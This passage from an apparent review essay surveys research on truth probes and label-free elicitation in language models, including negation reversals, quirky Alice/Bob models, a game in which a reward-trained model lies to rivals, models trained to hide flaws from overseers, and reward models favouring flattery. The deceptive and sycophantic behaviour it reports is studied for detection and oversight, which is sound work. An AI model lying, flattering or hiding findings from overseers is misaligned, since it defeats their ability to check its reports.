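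Levinstein and Herrmann list "true and contains no negation" as one property the probes might have learned. A probe that tracked it would call every negated statement false and be right about half the time on those statements. "True XOR negated" reverses the labels on negated statements, so a probe that followed it as closely as it followed truth on affirmative statements would be right about 18% of the time. The actual scores fall in between, which suggests that the probes learned a mixture that leans toward reversal.

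More data helped surprisingly little. When the researchers added the affirmative versions of the test statements and 550 labeled negations about companies, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tracked the reversal through the layers of Llama-2-13B. In early layers, the direction from false to true for affirmative statements about cities was opposite to the one for negated statements. The two directions were at right angles in later layers and aligned in still later ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the activations represent both truth and a feature like "close association", and that the angle between the two directions depends on which feature is more salient.

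The probability the model assigns to a text is another candidate. In Llama-2-70B, a larger version of the model, this probability correlated with truth at 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and at −0.63 for negated ones. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gave "France" a higher probability than any other country.

Training on statements together with their opposites made the probes generalize better. This worked even with "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", which don't contain "not". In both the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on these comparisons correctly labeled over 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary.

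The reversal returned in the 13B model when its probe was trained on only one kind of comparison. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reexamined how well Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred from "larger than" to "smaller than" statements. The 13B model's probe was 7% accurate. The 70B model's probe did not reverse, but its 55% accuracy was only slightly better than chance. A classifier given only the words scored 0%, presumably because a large first number makes a statement likely to be true in one set and false in the other.

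### Separating the two directions

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that truth takes up two directions in a model's activations. In their description, a statement's activations are roughly

average for its topic + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, while p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction, t_G, works the same way for affirmative and negated statements. t_P reverses under negation because it follows the product τp, which is "true XOR negated" written as +1 or −1.

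True and false affirmative statements therefore differ along t_G + t_P, and true and false negated statements differ along t_G − t_P. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns t_G + t_P. How well it does on negated statements depends on |t_G|² − |t_P|², the same calculation as in the table of relative sizes. Developers who train on both kinds of statement can average the two directions, which cancels t_P.

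Bürger and colleagues found this pattern in several models, including Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B. According to a summary of *Truth is Universal*, their method labeled simple statements with 94% accuracy and detected lies the model itself produced in more realistic scenarios with 95% accuracy. Logistic regression reached 79% on those scenarios, and CCS 73%.

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) measured the effect in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the false statement always scores higher.

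| Direction | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on affirmative statements | affirmative statements | 0.981 |
| Trained on affirmative statements | negated statements | 0.079 |
| General truth direction | negated statements | 0.954 |

The cosine between the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements was −0.415, where 1 means the same direction and −1 means the opposite direction. If these two truth directions are equally long, t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G, so we would expect the reversal.

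Vicidomini also mixed affirmative and negated pairs and, without using labels for truth or negation, looked for the direction along which the two statements in each pair differed most. That direction had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with t_P and only 0.16 with t_G. In this model, a label-free method that relied on salience would have found the labeling that resembles grue.

The direction a probe finds also depends on the layer and the model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on affirmative statements classified similar statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. But between layers 4 and 10 they reversed the labels of nearly all negated statements, and they stopped doing so only in the middle layers. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the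 negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B but succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. This suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently, although any AUC above 0.5 counted as success.

A model can also represent whether a negated statement is true even when a probe misclassifies it. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined two base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants. Some probes separated true from false negated statements perfectly. But probes trained on simple statements scored false negated statements higher than true ones on average, by 1.28 standard deviations in one model and 1.43 in the other, apparently because they had learned whether the city and country belonged together. After the models were fine-tuned on sample answers, the same kind of probe scored true negated statements higher, by 0.69 and 3.05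 standard deviations.

Negation is now a fairly manageable problem for simple facts if developers include negated statements in the training data. *Social Priors* (2026) used the method of Bürger and colleagues to find a general truth direction in Qwen3-32B, which had an AUC of 1.0 within affirmative statements and within negated ones. Kept fixed, the direction scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on new statements across the study's 15 models, and fine-tuning did not make it worse.

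One reader asked Bürger whether the general direction might be a combination, such as "true XOR in French", which would work on all the English statements but reverse on French ones. Bürger answered that nobody can test every possible change in the data, but that the direction had worked on new topics, new types of statement and the realistic scenarios. Those successes count against many rivals, but not against one defined by a feature that never varied in the tests.

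### From simple facts to other tasks

Truth probes can be tested on larger changes than the addition of "not". *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B on various datasets. Probes trained on one of five types of truth worked well on the others. But probes trained on sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, failed to transfer to those five types. Probes trained on a form of lying called "expectation-inverted" had an AUC of about 0.28 on the five types, so they tended to rank false statements above true ones.

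*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had AUCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. On HaluEval, a further dataset, they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, although a probe trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.99. The directions for TruthfulQA and HaluEval were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.08.

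A model may have a general truth direction even if probes transfer poorly. Bürger and colleagues found one that probes trained on affirmative statements had missed. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Joint training also helped in *The Confidence Manifold*, where it improved the AUC for Mistral-7B by 42 percentage points on one dataset and 33 on another, but it hardly helped the older GPT-2 models.

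However, joint training may not help with unchecked items, because it requires labels from every domain, and the domains people care about most may be the ones where nobody can supply them. If the general direction appears only once developers include the difficult domain in training, they can't use it to produce the labels they needed for that training.

Part of the difficulty may come from assuming that a single direction runs from false to true. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) trained probes on 16 models to find one direction for true statements and another for false ones. The two directions weren't exact opposites, and they were less opposed in the probes that generalized better. A statement's representation can therefore move away from "true" without moving equally far toward "false".

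Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, studied statements that are neither true nor false. They trained a probe to separate true statements from all others, changed the labels in a controlled way, and measured how far the boundary moved. Claims from well-known fiction moved it relatively little. Claims about things probably absent from the models' training data moved it most, and a probe's user is also least likely to have labels for such unfamiliar subjects.

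### Why models have truth directions at all

Something in the model's training, and not the probe alone, creates the separation along these directions. When Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones, their probes' AUCs fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues suggest that false statements tend to occur together, so a model can predict text better by tracking whether the text so far has been true. They examined news articles in which annotators had marked descriptions of events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% were false. If falsehoods occurred independently, two descriptions from the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time. The actual rate was about 0.09%, twice as high.

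They then trained tiny language models on sequences with two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". In a fraction ρ of the sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. With a large number of possible attributes, knowing which kind of sequence it is saves a model this many bits in predicting the second attribute:

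H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

The saving is one bit when half the sequences are true and only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, a one-layer model learned to separate true sequences from false ones. It memorized the facts within the first 1,000 batches of training data, but the truth direction emerged abruptly after about 7,500 batches.

This is a plausible account of how a truth direction could arise, and the news articles support its main assumption. But the "correct" attribute in these experiments is the one that most often follows the subject in training. If most of the training text repeated a misconception, the same mechanism would put that misconception on the true side. The experiments therefore explain equally well how a model could acquire a direction for "what people usually write". Marks and Tegmark acknowledge a similar limitation, that their simple, uncontroversial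 statements can't separate truth from common belief.

### Uniformity as a projectibility criterion

The failures with negation led Herrmann and Levinstein, the philosophers who had reported them, to ask when we should count something inside a model as a belief. Their paper *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four requirements, which a representation can meet to varying degrees. It should be accurate on matters the model can be expected to know, and logically coherent. The model should use it in producing its output. It should also be uniform, meaning that we can read it the same way in every domain.

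The uniformity requirement excludes a direction that reverses when the subject changes, even if it separates true from false perfectly within each subject. The "true XOR negated" direction fails because reading truth from it requires changing the sign whenever a statement contains "not". As a criterion of projectibility, uniformity means that we should extend a reading to new cases only if the same reading has worked across many kinds of cases. This resembles Goodman's overhypotheses, in which evidence about other bags of marbles supports a conclusion about a new bag.

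As a grue speaker might object, the reversing direction is perfectly uniform if we use it to read "true XOR negated". But we can use labels for negated statements to determine which reading gives the truth. In a domain without labels, we have to infer that the reading stays the same, so uniformity supports the induction without removing the need for it.

The requirement also does little to rule out rivals based on belief. "What most people believe" could have a single direction that works the same way for geography, medicine and history. Herrmann and Levinstein recognize that many properties coincide with truth on any data that people can label confidently. They also call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, chosen partly because a uniform representation is useful to us. A model could fail the test because it tracks truth differently in different subjects, and better tools might later reveal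 a pattern that linear probes miss.

### Predictive features that people can't recognize

Researchers could test for "true XOR negated" because they had a name for it and could write sentences that exposed it. The philosopher Cameron Buckner raised a harder possibility in his 2020 paper on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. An altered photograph of a dog may look unchanged to us while a network confidently labels it a cat.

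Buckner drew on experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that challenged many researchers' view that such errors came from noise the network had memorized from its training data. Ilyas's team altered images so that a network misclassified them, then trained a second network on the altered images using the wrong labels. To a person, the new training set looked mislabeled, with dogs labeled as cats, for example. Yet the second network classified unaltered images far better than chance. The alterations must have contained features that help predict the correct labels, even though people can't see them.

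In Buckner's view, people might dismiss such a feature as a grue-like oddity because it matches nothing in human perception or language, but it has made successful predictions on new images, which "grue" has never done where it differs from "green". Some sciences might even progress by using features that only machines can detect.

Buckner warned that some features that predict well could be artifacts, like the lens flares that a camera adds to a photograph. A lens flare can help predict where the sun is, but it depends on the camera as well as the scene, and it may disappear with a different lens. He argued that researchers need a theory of the artifacts that neural networks produce before they can decide which unfamiliar features to rely on.

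For truth probes, a feature of this kind would be difficult to rule out by adding more varied statements. Developers can include sentences with "not" or in French, but they can't deliberately vary a feature they don't know exists.

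## Models trained on one evaluator's mistakes

If researchers choose the evaluator's mistakes themselves, they at least know what the rival labeling is. When a model learns errors that follow a known rule, the researchers can tell whether a probe found the truth or the evaluator's belief.

### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, wrote 12 sets of questions with two possible answers and fine-tuned eight language models on each set. This gave them 96 "quirky" models. When the name "Alice" is in the prompt, a quirky model answers correctly. When the name is "Bob", it makes a systematic error. (In the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, Alice was the character with misleading opinions. Here she is always right.)

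Bob makes errors that a careless person might make. He thinks the largest city in a region is its capital, and he accepts a claim about who wrote a book if the author's first name is right. In arithmetic, he adds one to the first digit of the result.

| Statement | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 34 + 25 = 59 | true | false |
| 34 + 25 = 69 | false | true |
| 34 + 25 = 58 | false | false |

Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts, using her answers as labels. On those prompts, the correct answer and the answer the model will give are the same, so we can't tell from the training data which of them a probe has found. The two differ on Bob's prompts wherever his rule gives the wrong answer. In the hardest test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. For addition, they measured difficulty by the size of the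 smaller number.

They scored each probe by how much of the gap it closed between two reference probes. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers on his own prompts set the bottom of the scale. On hard questions, its average AUC for the correct answers was 0.53. A probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts set the top, at 0.87. A probe with an AUC of 0.79 therefore closes about three-quarters of the gap.

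| Method | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference in means | 76% | 69% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |
| Top principal component | 66% | 54% |

All seven methods mostly tracked the truth rather than the model's output. This is good evidence against the worry that a probe trained where a model is truthful will just predict what the model is about to say. The results also improved with more capable models.

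Probes in the middle layers usually gave the correct answer whichever name was in the prompt, but some probes in later layers matched the model's output instead. That makes sense, because a model has to compute its answer by the last layer. Someone with labels only for Alice's prompts can't tell the two kinds of probe apart, since both do well on those prompts.

Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed choosing the earliest layer at which the probe's advantage over chance, on questions like those in training, is at least 95% of the best at any layer. If the best AUC is 0.90 and chance is 0.50, the rule picks the first layer to reach 0.88. This is a projectibility criterion, because it chooses between probes that fit the checked items about equally well. The reason to trust it is that it worked on these models.

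CCS and the top principal component rarely followed the output, although they were less accurate overall. Training them on all the questions, including Bob's, as their inventors intended, made them worse. CCS then closed only 15% of the gap and the top principal component 36%. Mallen and colleagues concluded that these methods are valuable for their inductive bias, not for working without labels.

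### What Alice's accuracy leaves open

Alice is always right, so the labels "true" and "what Alice would say" agree on every question in the experiment, including those with Bob's name in the prompt. A probe that detected Alice's answer in the activations would get the same score as one that detected the truth. There is some reason to think the probes could be detecting Alice's answer, because probes trained on Bob's answers in his own prompts didn't follow the model's output on Alice's prompts either. The models may keep both characters' answers available whichever name is in the prompt.

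Mallen and colleagues considered a related "Chameleon" hypothesis, in which a model has one central representation, either of the truth or of what some typical speaker believes, and adjusts its output to suit the context. A probe for the typical speaker's view is still useful if that speaker is usually right, but it would fail on the misconceptions that typical speakers share.

The probes' results also depended on how the questions were worded. For the model Mistral 7B, the researchers replaced the single form of each question with one chosen at random from ten or more. Logistic regression on contrast pairs then closed 83% of the gap, down from 87%. CCS fell from 67% to −1%, slightly worse than the probe trained on Bob's errors.

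The same probes can also be used without deciding what they measure. For each question, the researchers listed the probes' outputs at every layer. They learned what these lists normally look like on Alice's easy questions and flagged questions with unusual lists. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUC of up to 0.95. The detector seems to respond mostly to the change in behavior rather than just to the name, because it did worst on three sets of questions where the models behaved similarly for both names. It identifies answers that need checking but doesn't supply the right ones.

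The most important limitation, which Mallen and colleagues state themselves, is that a quirky model uses a truthful mechanism on the questions people can check and a different one elsewhere. Another model might use a single mechanism throughout, such as the human simulator, that never tracks truth but happens to match it wherever people can check. Bob's name also marks his errors, whereas nothing marks a real evaluator's errors. For a closer test, Finke (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, has since trained models that don't report software flaws they have found when they predict that the overseer doesn't know the answer.

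### A probe that gets everything backward

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies this ambiguity with a simpler game. The prompt gives a language model a secret, either 0 or 1, which the model should tell to an ally. It should tell a rival the opposite. With allies, the true answer and the answer the game calls for always match. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between two possible labels "perfect aliasing".

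A version of Gemma-2-9B trained by reward lied to rivals every time. Jayabahu trained a truth probe on its conversations with allies, then tested it on conversations with rivals. At the final layer, the average AUC over three training runs was 0.006, so the probe ranked the false case above the true one in almost every pair. The same probe has an AUC of 0.994 for predicting the answer the game calls for, because with rivals that answer is always the opposite of the truth.

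Information about the truth was still present in the layer where the score was near zero, since a probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 there. That probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding rivals. Probes trained only on allies also scored 1.000 at some earlier layers, which fits the pattern in the quirky models.

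Small changes in training can determine which labeling a probe applies to new cases. In another test, Jayabahu compared two probes for the same Llama-3.1-8B model, each trained on allies under a different system prompt. Both labeled every held-out ally case correctly, so checking more allies could not have distinguished them. On the same rival cases, one had an AUC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

These results come from one game, and in most of the experiments the prompt states the secret, so a probe may only be detecting a stored copy of it. When the model had to work out the secret by comparing two numbers, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation did no better than chance through layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers. This is better evidence that the probe detects something the model computed. But the remedy needs correctly labeled examples of deception, which a developer who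 hasn't yet caught a model deceiving anyone may not have.

### Sixty-nine changes of subject

Researchers deliberately build errors into quirky models. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) looked for errors that arise without anyone planning them. They studied reward models, which judge which of two responses to an instruction is better and which developers use to train other models. In each of 69 tests, they trained a reward model on one kind of instruction and tested it on another.

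The largest model, LLaMA-30B, did well on the many tests that changed the subject or difficulty. After training on Python programming, it chose the better answer to questions about US history 84% of the time. After training on easy visual puzzles, it got 75% right on much harder ones. Someone who saw only these results could reasonably conclude that it had learned to judge whether a response follows the instruction.

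The remaining tests set that labeling against particular rivals. One used a request for an answer that was not in capital letters, along with a mention that a response in capitals would earn $100. Others used trick questions that people often get wrong, common misconceptions, or users who wanted agreement. Models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the response that would earn the money, repeated the misconception or flattered the user. Larger models did better when the subject or difficulty changed, but on average they did no better on these tests.

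Clymer and colleagues compared the reward model with a much cruder judge, which always picks the response to which the original language model assigns a higher probability. Across the tests, the reward model's choices matched this judge's 70% of the time and the correct answers 66%. "Resembles text from the internet" therefore described its choices slightly better than "follows the instruction".

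That doesn't mean the model had learned to measure probability. If it had, it should have copied the crude judge most closely after training on data where that judge was usually right, but the correlation was weak (0.2). Clymer and colleagues suggest that features common in the original training text, such as the manner of a helpful or agreeable person, may simply be more salient, though they regard their evidence for this as weak. The explanation is still plausible, and it would make the rival labeling a familiar one, since the internet is mostly a record of what people say and believe.

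They also compared several training methods on the 15 hardest and most varied tests. The score is each method's improvement over the crude judge, as a share of the model's performance when trained on the test subject itself. A perfect method would score about 48%.

| Method | Accuracy on the kind of data it trained on | Improvement on the new kind |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning (LoRA) | 94% | 4% |
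| Mass mean shift, which uses a difference in mean activations | 86% | 12% |
| CCS | 53% | 4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning fits the checked items best but improves little beyond them. Mass mean shift was the best method overall, but it was close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 tests. A good fit to the checked items doesn't show which of these methods to trust.

A few well-chosen labels sometimes helped a lot, but training did not always remove a rival rule that the labels ruled out. When the researchers replaced 6 of the 650 training examples with examples from the test set, the model's behavior changed completely on some tests, including one on flattery. In another case, the better response was always the shorter one in the training set and always the longer one in the test set. Even when 10% of the training examples came from the test set, the model still preferred short responses, although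 that rule no longer fit all its training data.

The models are old and small by the standards of 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. A model could also pass every test by imitating a careful human judge.

### Asking for a better evaluator

The method in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* labels each evaluator during training, then prompts the model for the judgment of a better one. It reduced both agreement with wrong sums and political slant, but eliminated neither.

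The labels helped because they were accurate, not because they added text to the prompt. When the experimenters shuffled the labels so they no longer matched the evaluators, the model accepted 47.6% of wrong sums, almost the same share as with no labels. The shuffled labels did not improve political balance either.

The arithmetic experiment is simple enough to write down the rules the model might have learned. The prompt displayed the reward for accepting a wrong sum as a percentage of its maximum, 1.5, so the labels in training ran from 33% to 100%. At 67%, accepting a wrong sum paid 1, the same as rejecting it. Here are two rules that earn the highest possible reward on wrong sums throughout training:

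| Label in the prompt | Reward for accepting a wrong sum | Rule 1: reject below 67% | Rule 2: reject from 33% to 67% only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 | accept | accept |
| 80% | 1.2 | accept | accept |
| 60% | 0.9 | reject | reject |
| 40% | 0.6 | reject | reject |
| 0%, never used in training | none given | reject | accept |

"What a better evaluator would say" is itself a projection. Rule 2 looks like grue, but there could be a sensible reason for a model to follow something like it. The paper raises the objection that a model may use a label to infer which real evaluator produced the reward. A label that fits no evaluator the model has encountered would then be implausible, and the model might ignore it and behave as it usually does.

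In the runs that succeeded, the model behaved much more as Rule 1 predicts. Its errors were rare with strict labels and rose as the labels described more easily swayed evaluators. The three failed runs don't support Rule 2, because in them the model never learned to use the label. But the way the experimenters chose which version of the model to keep helped them get Rule 1. Every 50 steps during training, they tested the model on a setting outside the training range, which the prompt would display as 17%, and they based their choice on the results. This test required knowing the correct sums, so it wouldn't be available to developers who needed the method for questions they couldn't answer.

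The political experiment is an easier test for the model. Its training labels were "strong progressive", "moderate progressive", "moderate conservative" and "strong conservative", so "unbiased" falls between labels used in training. Language models are also trained on a lot of text about what unbiased writing is. That background probably favors the ordinary meaning of "unbiased" over rival meanings that fit the same labels, much as entrenchment favors "green" over "grue".

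Evaluators can also fail in ways that have nothing to do with suggestibility. An evaluator who can't be swayed gives the right verdict on 7 + 5 because anyone can add 7 and 5, but would still report that the diamond is safe when shown the feed from the SmartVault's hacked camera. To get the truth from a label based on such an evaluator's verdicts, developers would have to describe every fault that matters, including faults they don't know they have.

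*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* reasonably answers part of this by arguing that describing feedback accurately is easier than giving accurate feedback. A developer who can't find the bug in a program may still know that the reviewer had five minutes and didn't run the code. The method doesn't need a perfect description to improve on treating every reviewer alike.

### Working backward from what the evaluator believed

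Developers could also make the correction themselves. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting each piece of feedback as a response to what the evaluator believed had happened. A high rating for a program with a hidden security flaw would then show only that the evaluator likes programs that seem to have no security flaws.

They aim to learn what evaluators value rather than which statements are true, but the same gap between fact and belief causes the trouble. In the simplest version, a rating is the total value of the features the evaluator believes are present, while the true worth counts the features that are actually present. Suppose, for illustration, that a working program is worth 5 and a security flaw changes its worth by v, which the developers don't know.

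| Program | Has a flaw | Evaluator believes it has a flaw | Rating | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | 5 | 5 |
| B | yes | no | 5 | 5 + v |
| C | yes | yes | −3 | 5 + v |

With programs A and B alone, every value of v fits the ratings. Even if the developers know exactly what the evaluator believed, they can't tell whether flaws matter. The evaluator noticed the flaw in program C, so 5 + v = −3 and v = −8. Program B is therefore also worth −3, although the evaluator gave it a 5. Lang and Forré use a similar pair of coding examples, in which a single detected flaw removes the ambiguity.

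Their general condition is that any two sets of values that predict the same ratings must also agree on the true worth of every case. Evaluators can meet this condition even if they are wrong about most cases, as long as they are right often enough about enough different features. This result is more hopeful than the theorems of Friedl and colleagues because it means developers can correct the evaluator's mistakes.

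This approach requires developers to know what the evaluator believed. If they wrongly assume that the evaluator noticed the flaw in program B, they will take the rating of 5 as proof that v is 0 and that flaws are harmless. They must also know which programs really contain flaws so that they can apply the value of −8 to the right ones.

The inference from C to B also depends on choosing "flaw" as the feature to project. Suppose someone replaces "flaw" with two features, "flaw the evaluator notices" and "flaw the evaluator misses". Program C then determines the value of the first but not the second. A flaw is surely just as bad when nobody notices it, but the ratings can't establish that.

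Lang and Forré relax the requirement for an exact model of the evaluator. A model with a richer set of features is enough if combinations of those features can reproduce both the evaluator's own features and the evaluator's beliefs about them. The richer model must still meet the condition on ratings. They suggest that the internal representations of a large AI model, adapted to mimic the evaluator's beliefs, might provide such a model, but they had not tested this in experiments.

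If that worked, the developers would be using a human simulator on purpose, to find where the evaluator went wrong. But they would also need a second reading of the same model that reports what is actually in the program, and they would need to know which reading was which. They could tell the two apart using checked cases in which the evaluator was mistaken, provided both readings kept their meaning on unchecked cases.

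## Math answers, political claims and online comments: what label-free methods pick out

Label-free methods have improved a good deal since CCS, whose negation test accepts any set of answers. In 2025, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reported that internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for consistent and mutually predictable labels, did about as well as training on correct labels.

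### How ICM scores a set of labels

ICM gives a set of labels the score

U = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled items) − number of contradictions

Here xᵢ is an item and yᵢ is its label. P is the probability the model gives that label after a prompt containing the other items and their labels. The sum measures mutual predictability, and α sets its weight. A contradiction is a pair of labels that can't both be right, such as "true" for two different answers to the same math problem.

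The paper illustrates the idea with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (cheating on the automatic checks of a program) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The table shows scores for four of the 16 possible labelings, with α = 1. The probabilities are made up, and within each row all four labels have the same probability.

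| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | Sum of logs | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, true, false, true | 0.9 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| true, false, true, false | 0.6 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 |
| false, true, true, false | 0.3 | −4.82 | 0 | −4.82 |
| true, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 | −2.21 |

The first three rows pass a negation test equally well. ICM selects the first because it fits what the model has learned about the word "harmless". This also lets ICM choose between the first row and the second, which has every label reversed, whereas CCS cannot determine which of those two is correct.

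The last row shows why ICM needs the penalty. After a long run of "true", another "true" is easy to predict. With α = 50, the researchers' starting value, the penalty would be too small in this example, and the last row would beat the first, scoring −12.3 against −21.1. ICM therefore also repairs contradictions directly.

Trying every labeling would take far too long, so ICM usually starts with about eight random labels. It then picks an item, gives it the label the model finds most probable, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. Sometimes it keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it recover from poor initial labels.

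### Results on ordinary tasks

The researchers used ICM's labels to fine-tune Llama 3 models and compared the results with training on labels they already had.

| Task | ICM | Existing labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school math problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question correct? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Is this reply more helpful and harmless than the other? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

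The existing labels were correct answers in the first two tasks and crowdworkers' opinions in the third.

Another task was to pick which of two blog posts a man had written. Hired annotators were right 60% of the time, while ICM reached 80%, the same score as with correct labels. A method that had found "what people would guess" should have scored about 60%, so this is good evidence that ICM can find something other than human opinion. But the annotators may have had only weak hunches, rather than a firm, mistaken belief that the model could represent.

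TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, would be a better test if the experiment didn't leak information about the answers. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues explained the problem in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026). ICM's consistency rule for this dataset requires two answers to the same question to share a label exactly when their correct labels match. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and the answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong. The rule therefore requires all four to share a label, and since four different cities can't all be the biggest, that label must be "false".

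ICM's errors also seem to follow a pattern. Its labels worked better as examples than correct labels that the researchers had randomly corrupted until they were only as accurate as ICM's. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's understanding of the task. A better fit helps when that understanding is close to the truth, but it could also make a wrong concept easier to learn.

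### Entrenchment inside a language model

Mutual predictability is a projectibility criterion much like Goodman's entrenchment. A model learns which labels go together from text that people wrote, so it favors concepts that people often use. "Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models", which introduced ICM, reports that the method did no better than guessing on a task designed to be impossible for it, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. Like entrenchment, this bias should exclude grue but does little to exclude "what people believe".

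Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, connected this criterion to description length. They defined the coherence of a set of answers as the log probability a model gives the whole set when it predicts each answer from the ones before it. The negative of this value is the number of bits needed to write down the answers in a code based on the model. ICM's score is closely related, but for that score the model predicts each answer from all the others.

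A grue speaker can make "all emeralds are grue" short by choosing a different code. Qiu and colleagues proved that, when some correct labels are available, the best code is the one closest to the process that produces the correct answers. By "best" they mean that it maximizes a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, and they warn that another method could do better in typical cases. They recommend a pretrained language model as the closest practical approximation. That is reasonable for many tasks, but on a subject where most writers are wrong, a model of what people write may approximate the truth poorly.

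Coherence can also favor an unpopular set of answers. In one of their examples, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% choose mustard or something else for burgers, and ketchup or something else for fries, split evenly among the four combinations at 17.5% each. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries are each chosen by 35% of people, so each is more popular than mayonnaise. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair, so it is the most coherent. In the same way, a minority's opinions could score well because they fit together closely.

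Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest solutions to difficult math problems, along with wrong solutions meant to be convincing. A far smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored the deceptive solutions higher when it judged them one at a time. The honest solutions scored higher when the researchers measured coherence, meaning how much the solutions to about five related problems raised one another's probability. Measuring coherence therefore corrected the weak evaluator's errors, but it might not have done so if all the deceptive solutions had relied on the same false theorem.

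### Bootstrapped prompting

Shrivastava and colleagues studied which parts of ICM matter. They took the gap between a model's accuracy with no examples and its accuracy with many correctly labeled examples in the prompt, and measured how much of it a method closes. Examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap, depending on the task. Random labels carry no information about which answers are true, so the examples must help in some other way, probably by clarifying the task and the expected form of the answer. A method can therefore do almost as well as correct labels without being good at telling the true labeling from its rivals.

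Their own method, bootstrapped prompting, uses a model's answers as examples for its next answers:

1. The model labels a random batch of items without seeing any examples.
2. Eight of those items go into a prompt with the model's labels, four "true" and four "false", and the model labels a new batch.
3. The labels from that batch become the examples for another round, with up to 128 in the prompt.

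Bootstrapping closed 83% to 100% of the gap when contradictions were removed after each round. It also labeled 1,000 items in about 40 minutes, whereas ICM took hours to label 256 with a 70-billion-parameter model.

ICM's inventors considered mutual predictability the main reason for its success, while Shrivastava and colleagues attribute it mostly to bootstrapping and consistency. They may disagree less than it seems, because each round of bootstrapping chooses labels that follow from earlier ones. This often makes the labels more predictable from one another, even though nobody computes a mutual predictability score.

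When the training sets grew from about 2,000 items to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by around 10 percentage points, while the label-free methods improved less or not at all, and some fell to nearly chance. Shrivastava and colleagues think the larger set of correct labels taught the model something new, whereas label-free methods can only bring out what it has already learned.

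### A professor's answer, exclamation points and the past tense

All these tests had favorable conditions. True and false items were about equally common, every item had a right answer, and no other feature was more salient than truth. In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, changed these conditions in their stress tests. They tested bootstrapped prompting, CCS, the top principal component and a probe trained on easy labeled items, as well as some new combinations.

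In the first tests, the researchers paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each math problem and asked whether the first was more correct. They then added a feature to one randomly chosen solution in each pair, so labeling by that feature would give the right answer only half the time. Each experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and added only one feature.

| Feature | Change | Effect on most methods' accuracy |
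|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The prompt adds that a professor gave the same answer as the marked solution | falls by more than 10 points |
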